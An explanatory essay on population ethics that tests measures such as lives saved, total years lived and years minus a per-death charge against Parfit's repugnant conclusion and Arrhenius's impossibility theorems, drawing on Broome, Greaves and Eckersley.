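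### Lives saved

A planner could aim to save as many lives as possible. Treating a girl with malaria would count towards this target, but preventing her birth would not. However, only people in danger can be saved, so the target can reward creating people who will be in danger.

Suppose 100 children are born beside a malarial swamp. Without treatment, 20 of them would die of malaria, but a clinic saves 15. Another 100 are born in a town with no malaria. The planner counts 15 lives saved in the first group and none in the second, although five children died in the first group and nobody in the second needed saving or died. If the planner subtracts deaths from lives saved, the first group still scores ten and the second scores zero.

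Counting prevented deaths as lives saved helps a little, because the planner would then prefer draining the swamp, which would save all 20 children, to running a clinic. But the planner would also want as many families as possible to settle there, because each additional 100 births would add another 20 lives to save.

Doctors can also save the same child more than once. If a girl recovers from malaria at three, measles at four and pneumonia at six, and would have died of each without treatment, her doctors could report three lives saved, even though she is one person and will still die eventually.

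The target can mislead even when nobody intends to create people in danger. Agencies usually estimate lives saved by comparing a programme with a forecast of what would happen without it, and a forecast with more births includes more deaths to prevent. This is partly why Stenberg and colleagues' estimate of child deaths prevented was as high as 147 million.

Lives saved is still a useful measure for a charity choosing between bed nets and vaccines for children who already exist. The planner could use it for decisions about births only by excluding people whose existence depends on the decision, and would then face the same reversals as anyone who counts only people who will exist anyway.

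### Total years lived

If we score outcomes by the total years people live, a birth adds 73 years on average at world life expectancy, and the death at the end subtracts nothing. Killing a woman of thirty removes the 48 years she had left. Letting life continue therefore scores better than sterilising everyone, which scores better than killing everyone. Most people would rank the three outcomes in the same order.

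There is also a good philosophical reason to count years instead of deaths. Broome, in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, argues that asking what harm death does you is the same as asking what good continuing to live would do you. He rejects the answers "everything" and "nothing", and says it depends on how much good you would lose. If he is right, a measure that counts people's good years already includes the harm of losing them.

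But the total does not depend on how the years are divided between people. If 100 people live for one year each, they have 100 years between them, more than one person who lives to 80. The planner would choose the 100 short lives, and the 100 deaths would not affect the choice.

The same problem arises on a larger scale, because the total number of years lived is the average population multiplied by the length of the period. If the world has room for 8 billion people and stays full, people will live a total of 800 billion years in a century, whether 10 billion of them die at 80 or 40 billion die at 20. If officials killed everyone on their twentieth birthday and a newborn immediately took each place, the total number of years lived would stay the same.

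Where there is room for more people, the planner would want more births and so have a reason to restrict contraception. At world life expectancy, the 28 million births a year in the Disease Control Priorities estimate would have added about 2 billion years of life. The planner would consider the women who wanted contraception only insofar as their having it or not affected how long people live.

Some of those years might make other people worse off. In *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, Greaves (2015) objects that policy analysts usually count only a life's value to the person living it. Ignoring the effects on everyone else is justified if those effects are comparatively small, but Greaves thinks overpopulation makes that assumption highly questionable. A planner could subtract these effects, though estimating them requires a view about whether the world has too many people or too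 few.

### Charging twenty years for each death

An obvious compromise is to count the years people live and subtract a fixed amount for each death. If a death costs 20 years, then

score = years lived − 20 × deaths

This means long and short lives no longer score the same. Over a century, 8 billion people who live to 80 score 600 billion, while 8 billion who live to 20 score zero. The table compares the formula with the measures it combines.

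| Outcome | Deaths | Years lived | Years minus 20 per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One person lives to 80 | 1 | 80 | 60 |
| 100 people live for one year | 100 | 100 | −1,900 |
| 10 people live to 80 | 10 | 800 | 600 |
| 1,000 people live to 21 | 1,000 | 21,000 | 1,000 |

Because everyone who is born dies once, subtracting 20 years for each death has the same effect as subtracting 20 years for each birth. If N people live for L years each, the score is N × (L − 20). A birth therefore raises the expected score only if the child's life expectancy is more than 20 years. At world life expectancy, a birth adds 53 on average, while a child who dies at five lowers the score by 15.

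This has the same form as Broome's single neutral level, w − c, with years of life in place of wellbeing. Philosophers call such theories *critical-level views*. *Population Ethics* gives their general formula as N × (Q − α), where N is the number of people, Q is their average wellbeing and α is the critical level. With years of life in place of wellbeing, setting α to zero gives total years lived. If α rises above 73, the average birth counts as bad again, and if α is enormous, the planner cares almost only about the number of deaths.

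A penalty for each death differs from a critical level if some people never die, because the critical level applies to everyone who is born and the penalty applies only to those who die. The two also differ if the count has an end date, because people still alive on that date have not incurred the penalty. A planner could then gain by arranging births shortly before the end date, even if most of the children would die soon after it.

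The 20-year charge is hard to justify. If Broome is right that the harm of death is the loss of future life, a charge on top of the lost years needs some other basis. Chappell suggested that death may also thwart people's plans, but a newborn has no plans. A charge for adding to a crowded world would apply even to people who never died, so it would not be a charge for death.

A fixed charge also creates a strange jump at the start of life. If the charge begins at birth, a baby who dies an hour later scores −20, while a pregnancy that ends an hour before birth scores zero. In her 2015 talk, Greaves suggested removing this jump by starting the charge at zero at conception and increasing it with age until it reaches its full size at about thirty.

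Suppose the charge rises steadily from zero at conception to 40 years at the age of fifteen and then stays there. A baby who dies at birth scores about −2, a fifteen-year-old who dies scores −25, and someone who dies at forty scores zero. These scores match the common judgment that a teenager's death is worse than a newborn's. But they also imply that every life that ends before forty is worse than no life at all, and many people who had a friend die at thirty-five would deny that.

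### Parfit's repugnant conclusion

If we subtract 20 years from each person's lifespan, 1,000 people who live to 21 contribute one year each, for a score of 1,000, while ten people who live to 80 contribute 60 years each, for a score of only 600. Even 601 people who live to 21 would outscore the ten.

Subtracting more years for each person makes the same problem arise with longer lives. If the deduction is 60 years, ten people who live to 80 score 200, while 201 people who live to 61 score 201. Whatever the deduction, a large enough population of people who live barely longer than that will score higher than any given population with long lives.

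The same pattern, in which many small surpluses outweigh a few large ones, leads to Parfit's repugnant conclusion that enough lives barely worth living outweigh a world of excellent ones. That conclusion follows from the *total view*, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. Broome's higher neutral level avoids the original conclusion, but Greaves notes that a version of it remains. Unlike the lives in Parfit's example, the lives of the people who live to 21 could be well worth living, since these people may be very happy until they die.

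*Population Ethics* describes several ways to defend the repugnant conclusion. People may misjudge it because they cannot imagine huge numbers, or because they picture themselves in one of the two worlds and would rather live in the happier one. They may also forget that a life barely worth living is good for the person who has it. A well-known example is a life with nothing but muzak and potatoes, though some philosophers think such a life would not be worth living.

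These defences work less well for the thousand people who die at 21. A thousand people is about the size of a secondary school, which is much easier to imagine than trillions, and a happy life to 21 is easy to recognise as good. People who still prefer the ten long lives probably understand the numbers. They may think that living to 80 matters more than adding 990 people who die young, and the formula cannot give that opinion enough weight.

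Raising the charge to avoid such cases creates worse ones. With a charge of 20 years, five babies who die at birth score −100 in total, while 101 people who live happily to nineteen score −101, so a planner choosing which group to create would choose the babies. This is a version of Arrhenius's objection to Broome's neutral level, and the objection gets stronger as the charge increases.

Another way to block the repugnant conclusion is to count each additional person for less. On *variable value* theories, a population's score is its average wellbeing multiplied by a function of its size that rises ever more slowly towards a limit. If lifespan measures wellbeing and the function is N/(N + 5), where N is the population's size, ten people who live to 80 score about 53 and 1,000 who live to 21 score about 21, so the smaller population ranks higher. But in a world of 8 billion, one more birth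 at the average lifespan would add almost nothing to the score, and the planner would choose much as if maximising average lifespan.

### Greaves on valuing whole outcomes

All these formulas assign a value to each outcome as a whole. A planner could instead start with a list of penalties for deaths at different ages, an approach Greaves criticised in a 2019 chapter, *Against 'the Badness of Death'*. Zionts and Millum quote her call for a "value function that simply evaluates states of affairs". On this view, analysts should score each complete outcome, including who lives in it and for how long, and then compare the scores.

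When a person might never have existed, how bad her death is depends on the alternative. A girl who dies at five has 75 fewer years of life than if she had lived to eighty, but five more than if she had never existed. A list of penalties has only one number for deaths at five, so an analyst who chose it for the first comparison would get the second wrong. As Greaves said in her earlier talk, a complete method has to compare dying at each age with never having been conceived.

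| What happens to the girl | Plain death count | Total years | Years minus 20 per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never exists | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She dies at five | −1 | 5 | −15 |
| She lives to eighty | −1 | 80 | 60 |

Her treatment is worth 75 under both formulas that count years, because the charge of 20 applies whenever she dies and so cancels out. The formulas differ on whether a short life is better than none. Under the plain death count, the treatment is worth nothing. Most medical decisions concern people who already exist, so analysts can often agree on the value of a treatment without agreeing on the value of a birth.

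Greaves's proposal leaves open which value function to use. Murray had wanted a measure that most of society could accept as reasonable, and Greaves considered whether people with different theories might at least agree on a formula. Many people think deaths between the ages of about fifteen and thirty are the worst. Someone with a critical-level view could get this result from a charge that increases with age. Someone who adds up wellbeing might get it by including other people's interests. Children cost a great deal to raise and do not work, so a death at fifteen comes after most of the cost and before most of the return. Greaves wondered whether this was callous, but noted that people in surveys mention lost investment.

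She doubted that the most plausible versions of each theory would agree. Her other suggestion was to treat the disagreement as uncertainty and average the scores, giving more weight to theories that seem more likely to be right. Averaging doesn't escape the problem above. If a planner gives equal weight to total years and to total years minus 40 per death, the average is total years minus 20 per death, and the option with a thousand people who die at 21 wins again.

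### What the impossibility theorems prove

Since every formula so far has a bad result, it is natural to look for a better one. Arrhenius has proved several theorems that limit what anyone can find. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out one of the simplest, which has four requirements:

- **Quality:** there is some equal population with excellent lives that is at least as good as any population, of whatever size, with lives barely worth living.
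- **Addition:** making everyone better off and adding people with good lives does not make things worse.
- **Equality:** if enough badly off people live alongside a well-off group, it would be at least as good for everyone to have the same life, somewhere between the two levels.
- **Dominance:** if two equal populations are the same size, the one in which everyone is better off is better.

Each sounds reasonable, but together they lead to a contradiction. Suppose every year of life is equally happy, so a longer life is better, and start with ten people who live to 80.

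1. Let the ten live to 81 and add 790 people who live for one year. By the addition requirement, this is no worse.
2. Let all 800 live for two years instead. The total is still 1,600 years, and everyone now has an equal share. By the equality requirement, this is at least as good.
3. Let all 800 live for three years. By the dominance requirement, this is better.

So 800 people who live for three years are better than ten who live to 80, which the quality requirement rules out if the ten are its excellent population. If 790 seems too few for the second step, a larger number can be used, since that step requires only that some number is enough. The same steps apply to any other excellent population.

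The four measures break down at different points.

| Measure | 10 live to 80 | 10 live to 81, 790 live to one | 800 live to two | 800 live to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Average lifespan | 80 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total years | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Years minus 20 per death | 600 | −14,400 | −14,400 | −13,600 |

Every step holds under total years, so that measure violates the quality requirement. The first step fails under the other measures, so they violate the addition requirement. The theorem proves that any complete and consistent ranking must violate at least one of the four requirements. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, concludes that choosing a theory in this field seems to mean choosing which intuition to abandon.

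The theorem does not show that all the measures are equally bad. The plain death count also fails the dominance requirement, because it gives the same score to 800 people who live for two years and 800 who live for three. This failure is avoidable, since the other three measures all meet that requirement. Some ranking may still be correct, because one of the theorem's requirements may be false. A growing number of ethicists reject the quality requirement and accept the repugnant conclusion. The theorem also concerns only which outcomes are better, not whether a planner may kill people to bring about a better one.

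One response is to give up completeness and leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. On a *critical-range* view, the planner uses a range of critical levels instead of one, and ranks two outcomes only when every level in the range gives the same order. For example, the range might run from zero to 40 years. With a critical level of zero, 1,000 people who live to 21 score 21,000 and ten who live to 80 score 800. With a level of 40, the scores are −19,000 and 400. The order reverses, so neither outcome is better. *Population Ethics* considers this approach less vulnerable to severe objections than the alternatives, because it avoids both the repugnant conclusion and the preference for creating terrible lives over good ones.

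Eckersley proves that at least two comparisons in such a circle must stay open. If the planner accepted all three steps above and refused only to compare the first population with the last, the steps would still imply how those two compare. Eckersley therefore argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should have uncertain objectives instead of a single function to maximise.

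Gaps in the ranking can prevent the planner from condemning a harmful policy. Suppose a policy shortens the lives of ten people from 80 years to 60 and also leads to the birth of a million people who live to 21. The policy is much better than doing nothing at a critical level of zero and much worse at 40, so the planner cannot call it worse overall, even though ten people lose twenty years each. This is the greedy neutrality that Broome objected to. The range still puts the three extreme plans in a sensible order. Killing everyone is worse than sterilising everyone, because people already alive lose decades of life, and sterilising everyone is worse than letting births continue for as long as newborns can expect to live past forty.
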